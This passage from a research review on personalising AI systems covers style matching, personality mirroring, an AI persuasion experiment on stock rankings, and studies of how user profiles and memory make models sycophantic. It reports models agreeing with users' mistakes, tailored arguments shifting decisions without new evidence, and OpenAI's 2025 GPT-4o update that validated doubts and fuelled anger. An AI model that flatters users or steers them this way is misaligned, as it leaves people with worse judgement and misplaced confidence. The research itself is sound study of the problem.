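Matching can appear to help on average even when one format is better for everyone. Suppose pictures give every student a score of 70, speech gives every student 60, and a class has 80 visual learners and 20 auditory ones. Half of each group sees pictures and the other half hears speech. The matched students are the 40 visual learners who saw pictures and the 10 auditory learners who heard speech, and they average 68. The unmatched students are the 40 visual learners who heard speech and the 10 auditory learners who saw pictures, and they average 62.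 The matched students score 6 points higher only because most of them got the better format.

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger describe a study in which researchers asked 183 students to remember 20 statements, and told some to picture each statement and others to think about how it sounded. Those who pictured the statements remembered more, whatever their supposed learning style.

### Decision software and websites

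In the 1970s and early 1980s, long before chatbots, some researchers hoped to design decision-support systems, which help managers analyse a choice, around each manager's thinking style, or "cognitive style". George Huber argued in *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs: Much Ado About Nothing?* (1983) that existing research on cognitive style gave designers no satisfactory basis for guidelines, and that more research was unlikely to provide one.

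Daniel Robey replied in the same journal, defending further research. In *Revisiting DSS Implementation Research* (1992), Maryam Alavi and Erich Joachimsthaler reviewed studies of how well organisations had introduced decision support systems. They found that users' training, experience and involvement mattered more than psychological factors such as cognitive style. This supports Huber on the practical question, since a company can train its managers without first testing how they think.

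John Hauser, Glen Urban and colleagues later tried matching on a website for the telecoms company BT. *Website Morphing* (2009) describes how the site used Bayes' rule to infer a visitor's cognitive style from their clicks, then changed its look and feel to match, for example by showing more graphics or more detailed data.

Suppose that half of all visitors are analytical, and that 60 per cent of analytical visitors click on a comparison table when they see one, against 30 per cent of the others. After one such click, the probability that the visitor is analytical rises from 50 to 67 per cent (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3)). If a second table gets the same response, and the two clicks are independent within each group, it rises to 80 per cent. (These figures are invented, but the method is the same.)

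The system learned from purchases which version worked best for each style, rather than assuming that analytical visitors should get the analytical version. It balanced testing versions against using the best one so far. Using data from 835 people, Hauser and colleagues estimated that this could raise intentions to buy by almost 20 per cent, close to the 21 per cent they would expect if they knew everyone's style perfectly.

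This method matches more carefully than most, and it shows that a system can act on an uncertain label. But it was designed to sell broadband, and the researchers did not test whether visitors chose packages that better suited their needs. A site could increase sales by getting visitors to overlook the cheapest package.

### Liking an AI with a similar personality

People seem to prefer chatbots that resemble them, at least in short conversations. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which people chatted with two versions of an OpenAI model and rated how close they felt to each. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

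In the first experiment, one version of the AI wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. More anxious participants felt closer to the anxious version, but anxiety made no detectable difference to how participants felt about the calm one. The second experiment compared an extraverted version with an introverted one. Extraverts felt closer to the extraverted version, but introverts showed no sign of feeling closer to the introverted one. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion are harder to convey in a brief written chat.

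The third experiment matched the AI to the participant's whole personality. The researchers gave 100 people a Big Five questionnaire and scored each trait from −2 to 2. They told one version of the AI to adopt the participant's scores and the other to adopt those scores with the signs reversed, so someone who scored 1 for agreeableness met one AI with a score of 1 and another with −1. Sixty-four participants felt closer to the AI that matched them, and the average effect was medium (d = 0.57).

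Some of this effect may come from tone rather than similarity, because the mirroring AI also wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones. If most participants were fairly pleasant people, an AI with the opposite personality would often have been unpleasant, and almost anyone might have preferred the mirroring one. The experiment did not include an ordinary polite chatbot, which people might have liked just as much.

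The measure of closeness also favours the mirroring AI, because two of the six statements participants rated were about whether the AI was similar to them or different from them. The researchers designed one AI to be similar and the other to be different, so these ratings could differ even if people enjoyed both conversations equally.

People may prefer a style unlike their own. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025), ten people adjusted nine features of a chatbot's language until they liked the result. More agreeable people preferred more authoritative answers, although an authoritative manner is not especially agreeable. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small. In *Rethinking directiveness in AI coaching chatbots*, a 2026 study, more extraverted and more conscientious users gave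 higher ratings to a chatbot that told them what to do. A system that copied the user's personality might miss preferences like these.

Similarity can also develop during the conversation. Scientific American reports on a 2026 study in which people discussed personal topics with an AI and afterwards described themselves in ways closer to the AI's personality. The shift was larger after longer conversations, and people who shifted more enjoyed the conversation more.

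None of these experiments tested whether people reasoned better, since the participants had no problem to solve. Feeling close to an AI could make a person either more willing to consider its objections or less likely to check its claims.

### The stock-ranking experiment

Rahman and colleagues tested whether personalisation changes decisions by having an AI argue for a ranking of shares. They recruited 240 Americans who had invested in shares before. Each participant saw real market data on three unnamed drug companies, with a case for and against investing in each, and ranked them as long-term investments. Participants then discussed their rankings with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again.

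The researchers rotated the AI through all six possible rankings of the three companies, so its recommendation didn't depend on what the participant thought or needed. Each time, the AI presented its ranking, defended its first choice, compared the companies in pairs and then summed up.

The AI adapted its manner to the Big Five scores of half the participants, changing things like its tone, punctuation and reply length. Extraverts, for example, got exclamation marks and emojis. The other half got a flat tone. Separately, the AI tailored its arguments for half of the participants, linking every reply to at least one fact about their life, such as their job, income or household. It also presented their values as reasons, for instance by telling someone that they would rather own something that lasts. The four groups of 60 people therefore received both kinds of personalisation, only the adapted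 manner, only the tailored arguments, or neither.

| Outcome | Manner: flat → adapted | Arguments: general → tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% → 53.3% | 35.0% → 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 1.25 → 1.22 | 0.98 → 1.48 |
| Shift in willingness to invest, towards the AI's ranking (−200 to 200) | 29.2 → 25.8 | 27.4 → 27.6 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.79 → 4.86 | 4.46 → 5.20 |
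| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.46 → 5.35 | 5.38 → 5.42 |

The second row shows the total number of places that companies moved towards their positions in the AI's ranking. For example, if a participant had ranked the companies B, A, C and the AI argued for A, B, C, adopting the AI's ranking would count as a movement of 2, because A and B would each move one place.

Tailored arguments increased the proportion of participants who changed their ranking by 24 percentage points and moved people closer to the AI's recommendation, although the arguments contained no new evidence about the companies. Personalisation was not the only influence, since 26.7 per cent of the people who received neither kind of personalisation also changed their ranking.

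The result for manner is less clear, because the researchers detected no reliable effect but did not rule one out. The rise from 40.8 to 53.3 per cent would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.044). But they tested eight outcomes, which made a significant result by chance more likely, and the p-value was 0.351 after correcting for this. Even if the adapted manner did make people reconsider, it did not bring them closer to the AI's ranking.

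Even the effect of tailored arguments may be smaller than the first row suggests. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company, and tailoring made no detectable difference to these ratings. The researchers chose companies that were about equally good investments, so a slight change of opinion could have been enough to reverse the order of two of them. Tailored arguments might have less effect when the options are further apart, such as a very good job and a very bad one.

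Participants noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI on seven other measures, including trust, intelligence, likeability and answer quality, did not detectably change. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss a large effect on its users' decisions. People who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved towards it the most, even though they judged its advice less correct than others did. This was partly because they had more room to move.

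The experiment cannot show whether personalisation improved anyone's reasoning, because there was no correct ranking. It also did not test matching by the standard of the two tables, because "manner" meant personality rather than thinking style, and the researchers compared an adapted manner with a flat one, not with one suited to somebody else. Participants noticed the change of manner much less than the tailored arguments, so a stronger change might have had more effect.

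### How much does personalisation add to persuasion?

Larger studies, mostly about politics, have often found that personalisation adds little. Rahman and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that AI-written political messages based on people's demographic and political profiles were no more persuasive than messages written for everyone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Personalisation had a smaller effect than either extra training for persuasion, which made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, or changes to their instructions, which made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive.

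According to Rahman and colleagues, AI given its opponents' demographic details persuaded them more often than human debaters did in short online debates. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies of printed health materials, which found that text tailored to readers was more effective at changing their behaviour.

These results are compatible if personalisation works best when the personal facts are relevant to the decision. A person's income and household affect how much risk they can afford to take with their savings, so an argument that mentions them may give a better reason, or at least seem to. A voter's age and sex are much less useful for tailoring an argument on most political questions. Rahman and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but their experiment combined so many facts and values that they could not tell which mattered.

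Matching an AI's personality to the user's seems to do more to make people like it than to make it persuasive. In one experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe, a dominant system was more persuasive but less popular. Matching the system's manner to the user's personality made people rate it more highly, but didn't make it more persuasive. In another experiment, the AI's personality affected how trustworthy and competent people thought it was, but not how much they gave to charity. There are exceptions, including a study in which advertisements that matched people's personalities got more clicks and purchases.

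Persuasion improves a person's judgement only if it moves them towards the truth. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that conversations with AI, personalised to what each person believed, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for at least two months. This was probably an improvement. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques that made their models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a more persuasive AI could leave people with worse beliefs.

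### Imitating the user's reasoning

Some researchers try to make the model reason as the user would, instead of only changing how it presents an answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RPM*, call this reasoning-level personalisation. Their system works from a record of a person's past decisions, such as product reviews with star ratings:

1. A language model lists the features of each past item that may have influenced the person, such as a complaint about battery life.
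2. It groups similar features into broader factors, such as reliability.
3. The system calculates how the person responded when each factor was present. If 10 reviews mentioned reliability and the person gave two stars in 7 of them, the score for two stars is 0.7.
4. The model writes an explanation that connects the features of each past item to the rating that the person gave.
5. When a new item arrives, the system finds past items with similar features and gives the model their explanations as examples to follow.

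Kim and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on four tasks. For product ratings from one to five stars, the model's average error was 0.361 stars without personal information, 0.312 with the best competing method and 0.259 with the full system. For tagging films as a particular user had, its accuracy was 43 per cent without personal information, 53 per cent with the best competing methods and 56 per cent with the full system.

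These results show that the system can predict people's answers, but not that it can help people reach better ones. If the man in Leeds always forgets to count the extra rent, a perfect imitation of his reasoning will leave it out too. One of the four tasks treated each country in an opinion survey as a single user, so it did not involve individuals.

The explanations may not describe how users actually thought. The model writes them after seeing the person's answer, so it only has to produce plausible reasoning for that answer. Kim and colleagues had paid workers rate the system's reasoning, and the ratings were favourable. But these workers were not the users themselves, and could only judge whether the reasoning looked convincing and fitted the record.

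Models can also imitate a general thinking style. TechRadar's *How applying cognitive diversity to LLMs could transform the user experience* describes an experiment based on the theory behind Kirton's inventory, which places people on a scale from adaptive (preferring more structure) to innovative (preferring less). The researchers explained the theory to a language model and gave it three design problems. Its solutions were more workable and closer to existing approaches when it was instructed to be adaptive than when it was instructed to be innovative.

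In TechRadar, an engineering professor who works with Kirton's inventory argues that models should use this ability to give people answers that match their thinking style. The experiment, as she describes it, does not support this, because it compared instructions but did not test whether adaptive people do better with adaptive solutions. Someone repairing a bridge probably needs a workable idea even if they enjoy breaking rules, and an adaptive person who has run out of conventional ideas may need an unconventional one.

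### When personalising makes the answer worse

A personalised answer can also be less accurate, which gives the user worse material to reason with. *PrefDisco*, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, measured this on ten sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday social situations. Each model answered under three conditions: it received only the question, it also received a full profile of a simulated user's preferences, or it had to discover those preferences by asking.

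Across all models and subjects, 65.2 per cent of answers were correct without personalisation. The figure fell to 61.8 per cent when the models received the profile and to 60.1 per cent when they had to ask about preferences. Most of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy those preferences, not from the extra conversation. Accuracy fell by 12.1 per cent on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but rose by 5.4 per cent on a test of common sense.

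Li and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics teaches models a narrow set of methods that earn high rewards. A model asked to explain a problem to a beginner may have to avoid calculus, and may then fail to find another way to solve it. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

The benchmark also measured how well the answers fitted each simulated user's preferences, on a scale where the generic answer scores 0 and the answer written with the full profile scores 100. For example, if the generic answer is rated 3 out of 5 for fit, the answer written with the profile 4, and the answer written after asking questions 2.8, the last scores −20, because it fell below the generic answer by a fifth of the improvement the profile gave.

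The 29 per cent of attempts that did worse than a generic answer were 61 of 210 averages, each for one combination of a model and a subject, which does not mean that 29 per cent of individual answers got worse. Some of the negative scores were tiny, such as −0.1, and could be due to chance, while the worst was −50.4, for OpenAI's o3 on a test of logic.

Models that asked more questions generally gave answers that fitted the user better, with a correlation of 0.445. When the researchers made the models ask two, four or eight questions, the answers fitted users better on social topics but worse on mathematics and science.

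The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less accuracy. The preferences concerned communication, such as how much jargon to use, and the users were simulated. The benchmark therefore does not show whether a real person would have understood the personalised answers better. An explanation that a beginner can follow might be worth a small loss of accuracy, but only if the beginner can tell when it is wrong.

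## Does personalisation make a model more sycophantic?

In most tests, giving a model information about a user makes it more likely to agree with that user when it should object. The increase ranges from almost nothing to 45 percentage points, depending on the model, the form of the information and the kind of question.

### How it could happen

Developers train chatbots to produce answers that score well on a set of reward signals. As OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Sycophancy towards a particular person could arise from this in four steps:

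1. Some users, or the automated judges that stand in for them, score an agreeable answer above a correct one.
2. Training then makes agreeable answers more likely in general.
3. A user profile or an earlier chat gives the model clues about what this person believes and how they like to be answered.
4. The model uses those clues to produce the answer that such a person would probably score highly.

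Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, similarly describe personalisation as information that helps a model predict which response will earn the most reward.

Suppose 70 per cent of users reward a frank correction and 30 per cent reward agreement. A model that can't distinguish the two groups gets the most approval by correcting everyone. If profiles reveal who belongs to which group, it gets more by correcting the 70 per cent and agreeing with the rest. Personalisation could therefore make a model sycophantic towards some people even if most people dislike sycophancy.

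### Two weeks of real chats

Jain and colleagues recruited 38 students at American colleges, who each sent an average of 90 messages over two weeks to a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini, asking whatever they would normally ask an AI. The researchers then put ten new questions to five models. In each question, the writer described a personal conflict, for example over travel or eating habits, and asked whether they had been wrong. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the writer was at fault, so an answer that found no fault at all was sycophantic. GPT-4o judged whether each answer suggested any wrongdoing.

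The models answered with no background, with a participant's full chat history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
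| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in about 75 per cent of its answers, up from 30 per cent without one. These figures may be low, because an answer with even a hint of criticism did not count as sycophantic.

The profile itself may not have caused the increase. Jain and colleagues inserted it with a prompt that told the model to personalise its answer, and they suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. They also built their own memory system, because companies do not let outside developers use the memory features of products such as ChatGPT. A commercial system might select and present memories differently.

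The researchers also tried unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the participant. These raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article for MIT, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Llama's result is hard to interpret because long contexts often made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude 55 per cent of its unrelated conversations.

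### Separating the possible causes

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta published an experiment that separates the effects of length, profile and conversation. They generated 3,298 messages tailored to 953 fictional people, each with a one-paragraph profile and a long chat history. Each message invited the model to agree with a claim about facts, a moral dispute, the user's abilities or work, or the nature of AI. Fourteen models answered each message once under every condition.

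An automated grader based on Gemini received a note on whether each claim was valid, so it could distinguish deserved agreement from inappropriate agreement. Its verdicts matched human reviewers' about 92 per cent of the time. Without personalisation, the models agreed inappropriately in about 22 per cent of their answers.

| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
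|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 points |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 points (could be chance) |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| The user's own long chat history | +1.7 points |
| A different person's long chat history | +2.2 points |
| The user's profile, then the maths conversation | +2.42 points |
| The user's profile, then their chat history | +3.53 points |

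The profile increased agreement only when it fit the person for whom the researchers had written the message. Somebody else's profile had no clear effect. Length alone does not explain the increase either, since 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) of technical conversation slightly reduced agreement.

With chat histories, by contrast, a stranger's history raised agreement at least as much as the user's own. A history in which only about a tenth of the text was personal had a similar effect. Any personal conversation may make a model more agreeable, whoever it came from.

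The profile's effect also depended on how close it was to the message. It added 6.97 points when it came directly before the message, but only 3.87 when the technical conversation came between them. It added just 1.82 points on top of the user's chat history, perhaps partly because the history already contained much of what was in the profile. When someone with a stored profile opens a new chat, the profile comes directly before their first message, which is the arrangement that had the largest effect.

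The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was 5.2 points for factual claims and 11.6 points for claims about the AI itself, such as the claim that it has feelings for the user.

These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the users were fictional. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such users have clearer and more consistent preferences than real people, and that every message related to something in the user's profile. A real person might ask about something unrelated to their profile, such as a tax form.

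### When memory keeps the mistake and loses the correction

Condensed notes seem to cause more sycophancy than the conversations they come from. Most models in Jain and colleagues' study showed this pattern, and so did the Meta experiment. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Recalling Too Well*. They work at Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses.

The researchers generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. The model later answered a multiple-choice question for which the user's belief implied a wrong answer. It was given either the full conversation or notes extracted from it by one of three commercial memory systems. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any background switched to the user's wrong answer.

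On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 per cent of the time when it had the full conversation and 41.2 per cent of the time when it had notes from a memory system called Mem0. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.6 and 40.2 per cent. On science and medicine questions, GPT-5.2 switched 1.1 per cent of the time with the conversation and 3.5 per cent with the notes.

The notes were worse because they mostly recorded what the user had said and left out the assistant's reply. Suppose the man in Leeds says he will recover his moving costs in four and a half months, and the chatbot corrects him. A system like this might store only "expects to recover moving costs in four and a half months". When he asks a month later how much he can spend on furniture, the model gets his mistake without the correction.

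Other results support this explanation. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's mistake or challenged it (43.7 against 42.1 per cent on moral questions). With Zep, a system that keeps more of what the assistant says, a challenge reduced the rate from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent. If the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9 per cent. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with summaries of both sides of the conversation, the rate fell from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent.

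The moral questions may exaggerate the problem. A model could treat a note about the user's values as a request for an answer based on those values, even though the researchers chose dilemmas on which most people agree. That interpretation would be unreasonable for a chemistry question, which may be one reason the effect there was so much smaller. The notes can also help. When the user's stored belief was correct, it led models that had been wrong to the right answer in 72 to 87 per cent of the moral cases.

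*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found large effects on factual questions too. It used questions containing false statements related to a user's profile, and scored models from 0 to 100 on how well they resisted agreeing with them. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the memory system. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

When Hu and colleagues looked inside the process, they found two likely causes. The memory systems retrieved notes even when none was relevant to the question. The models then gave each word of those notes more than twice as much attention, on average, as each word of the question. (Attention is a measure of how heavily a model weighs each part of its input, and only a rough guide to what determines the answer.)

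Some kinds of notes are particularly risky. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes notes about strong beliefs, notes about the user's identity, and notes that the user is an expert. Notes about expertise are hard for a designer to handle, because expertise is often a good reason to take someone's opinion seriously, but a model can defer to an expert who is clearly wrong.

### Advice and debate

Personalisation can also make a model question the user more. Kelley and Riedl created 500 fictional users by combining traits such as age, income and personality at random. Nine models answered the same questions with and without a description of one of these users. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two answers and chose the one with more of a given quality. If personalisation made no difference, GPT-4o-mini would choose the personalised answer 50 per cent of the time.

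| Task | Quality compared | Personalised answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Giving personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Giving personal advice | Softer, less directive wording | 70.0% |
| Giving personal advice | Acceptance of the way the user framed the problem | 26.8% |
| Judging a conflict from Reddit | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Judging a conflict from Reddit | Blame placed on the user | 50.3% |
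| Debating | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

Personalised answers were gentler in every setting. In advice, they were much less likely to accept the user's framing, but in debates they were more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl attribute this difference to the model's role. An adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, which helps it disagree. In a debate, the model acts more like a peer, and knowing the user makes it more important to stay on good terms.

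This explanation is plausible, but the measures are weaker than they look. The researchers had reduced each request for advice to a single question, such as how someone can avoid regretting a big purchase. Such a question gives a model little to accept or reject. If the description says that the user is anxious, the model can suggest that anxiety is the real problem, and the judge may count this as challenging the framing. That doesn't show that the model would contradict a user who had made a mistake.

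"Openness" in the debates mostly meant tentative wording, questions and acknowledgements of the other side, all of which a model can produce without changing its position. To test whether models actually changed position, Kelley and Riedl ran ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B. Telling the defending copy about its opponent did not make it give way more often, but it gave way significantly more often when the opponent filled its arguments with personal experiences. Some of those reversals may have been reasonable, since the defender's instructions allowed it to reconsider if an argument was compelling.

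Profiles made little difference when the question had a correct answer. The researchers gave the models about 1,000 multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, each followed by a statement that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer. This statement lowered accuracy by an average of 14 to 15 percentage points without a profile and 15 to 16 with one.

### Guessing a user's politics

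The studies so far mostly concern agreement sycophancy. Jain and colleagues also tested perspective sycophancy, in which a model presents information from the user's point of view without necessarily endorsing anything. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including abortion, immigration and taxes. Each participant saw two explanations per subject, one written with their chat history and one without, and rated how similar each was to their own political views on a scale from 1 to 4.

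On average, the chat history made no significant difference. The researchers then had the models guess each participant's politics from the history, and the participants rated the guesses. Claude's guesses were reasonably accurate for 45 per cent of participants and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71 per cent, though few of the students had used the chatbot mainly to discuss politics. When a model guessed a participant's views very accurately, its explanations were about a quarter to half a point closer to those views than when it could not infer them.

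This is a modest shift on a four-point scale and not obviously excessive. A conservative who asks for one policy on taxes and gets a conservative one has received a legitimate answer. The problem is that nobody asked the model to take their politics into account, and the participants would not normally have seen the other version. Explanations can also rate highly without personalisation, as GPT 4.1 Mini's scored 3.22 out of 4 when the model had no information about the reader.

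### Why the studies disagree

Gemini 2.5 Pro had very different results in two of these studies. A memory profile made it 45 points more sycophantic in the test by Jain and colleagues, but no model in the Meta experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues rose by more than 21.4 points. The common suspicion that fictional users exaggerate the effect cannot explain the gap, because the larger increase came from real people. The instruction to personalise may better explain it, since Jain and colleagues gave one and the Meta experiment supplied only a profile. The test by Jain and colleagues also used questions like "Was I wrong?", which invite reassurance, while many of the Meta messages contained a claim that the model could check.

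Jain and colleagues found that personalisation made models more forgiving of Reddit users who were at fault in a conflict. Kelley and Riedl also used such conflicts but did not find this, possibly because their methods differed. Their user descriptions were random, and the models were not told to use them. They also rewrote each conflict in neutral language, which removed much of the writer's self-justification. Their judge picked the answer that placed more blame on the user, whereas Jain and colleagues' judge checked whether an answer placed any blame at all. If two answers both blame the user mildly, Kelley and Riedl's judge has to choose one and will do so almost at random, while Jain and colleagues' judge would mark neither as sycophantic.

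All three teams used language models as judges. In the study by Jain and colleagues, GPT-4o's judgements matched those of the majority of human reviewers on 81.5 per cent of answers. Random errors would make differences between conditions harder to see but would not create any. But personalised answers tend to be warmer, and a judge that counts warmth as agreement will exaggerate the effect of personalisation. The Meta grader is less likely to do this because it was told which claims should be challenged.

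It is also unclear how conversation length affects sycophancy. Three of Jain and colleagues' models became more agreeable when given unrelated text from conversations generated by ChatGPT, but the Meta models became slightly less agreeable on average when given unrelated text from technical exercises. The tone of earlier answers may matter more than their number.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested profiles and retrieved memories separately on 13 models. Their measure of sycophancy worsened by 61.7 per cent on average, a result that does not depend on any of these three designs. Their scale is different, so the number cannot be compared with the percentage points above, but the direction is the same.

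### Does the model work out what the user wants to hear?

If the proposed mechanism is right, a model should be most agreeable towards people who seem to want agreement. Kelley and Riedl found some evidence of this in their debates. They had GPT-4o-mini rate how much each fictional user would want validation, and the models were significantly more open towards users with higher ratings.

Evidence from the other studies is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored their fictional users in a similar way. Without a profile, the models inappropriately agreed slightly less often with users who wanted validation than with other users. Adding a profile removed this difference, which is a change in the predicted direction, but the models still did not agree more with the users who most wanted validation. In the study by Jain and colleagues, how well a model understood a participant's personality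 did not significantly affect how much it agreed with them.

Telling a model that it is answering a particular person may be enough to soften its answers. In Kelley and Riedl's debates, a sentence or two giving only the user's age, sex, education, work and income made Qwen3 almost as open to a challenge as a full description of the user's personality did. A description of Washington, DC, about as long as the full profiles, had no effect. Perspective sycophancy is different, because a model can't present a subject from a user's point of view without some information about that view.

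### Where the tendency comes from

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it and models learn from their ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers to the same prompt. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
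|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from paid workers for Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from people in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred agreeable answers only slightly more often, and often when the user was right, in which case the preference is no cause for concern. But the result depends on who gives the ratings and what they think they are rating. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but lost by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

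A weak preference could still matter, because training can amplify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these collections, but they cite earlier work in which optimising Claude 2 more strongly for a model of human preferences increased some sycophantic behaviour. Good data could also make a model sycophantic. If most users in a collection are right, the model could learn that agreeing is rewarded without learning that the reward depends on the user being right.

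Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate answers, guided by written criteria called rubrics. The Meta team asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write rubrics for attractive qualities. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong.

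The team then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using rubrics for 20 such qualities. For each quality, they trained one copy to show more of it and another to show the opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of answers and the second in 36.9 per cent. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing at 1,000. It was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

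The researchers deliberately chose qualities likely to cause the problem. When they picked 20 qualities at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often this happens at AI companies. The effect was small compared with the 37.9 per cent that the same model reached with a neutral judge.

Training language models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite. Style-based personalisation is supposed to change only the manner of an answer, but a developer who trains a warm version of a model for users who like warmth may also give them worse information.

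### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind came from OpenAI's own training. According to the company, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to rely on the favourable results. Asking users whether they like an answer is unlikely to reveal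 sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to please them.

OpenAI wrote at the time that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Experiments by Jain and colleagues, the Meta team, and Bensal and colleagues have since provided some evidence of one. OpenAI also wrote in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. That is true, but it supports more personalisation, and letting people choose a personality does not by itself stop the model from agreeing with their mistakes.

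### Which models have researchers tested?

The newest models in these experiments are Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Companies have since released more capable models, and these results are a poor basis for predicting how they behave. Claude 4.6 Opus barely changed when it received a profile, which suggests that a developer can largely prevent the problem. But models can do well on one test and badly on another. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with a memory profile in Jain and colleagues' study, while its successor, GPT-5.2, adopted users' moral mistakes in 41 per cent of cases when it had notes from Mem0.

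Bhattacharjee and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Many people now use these modes for difficult questions. Extra reasoning might give a model more chances to detect a user's mistake or to find a justification for agreeing, and we can't tell which from the Meta experiment.

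## What does an agreeable AI do to a user's judgement?

People who talk to an agreeable AI end up more confident that they are right than people who talk to a critical one. It is less clear whether their judgement is worse than if they had used no AI, because even a sycophantic model can provide useful information.

### Why agreement misleads

Most models agree inappropriately only some of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence rather than worthless. Suppose an honest adviser says "you're right" with probability *a* when the user is right and *b* when the user is wrong. A sycophantic model agrees automatically with probability *s*, and otherwise answers as the honest adviser would. Its chance of saying "you're right" is therefore *s* + (1 − *s*)*a* if the user is right, and *s* + (1 − *s*)*b* if not. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between them:

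(*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose the man in Leeds is 60 per cent sure that he should move, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, hearing "you're right" from an honest adviser multiplies those odds by 4, so his confidence should rise to 86 per cent. If the model agrees automatically half the time, the multiplier falls to 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6), and his confidence should rise only to 69 per cent. But if he assumes that the model is honest, his confidence will still rise to 86 per cent.

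| How often the model agrees automatically (*s*) | Strength of "you're right" | What his confidence should become |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.0 | 86% |
| 25% of the time | 2.1 | 76% |
| 50% of the time | 1.5 | 69% |
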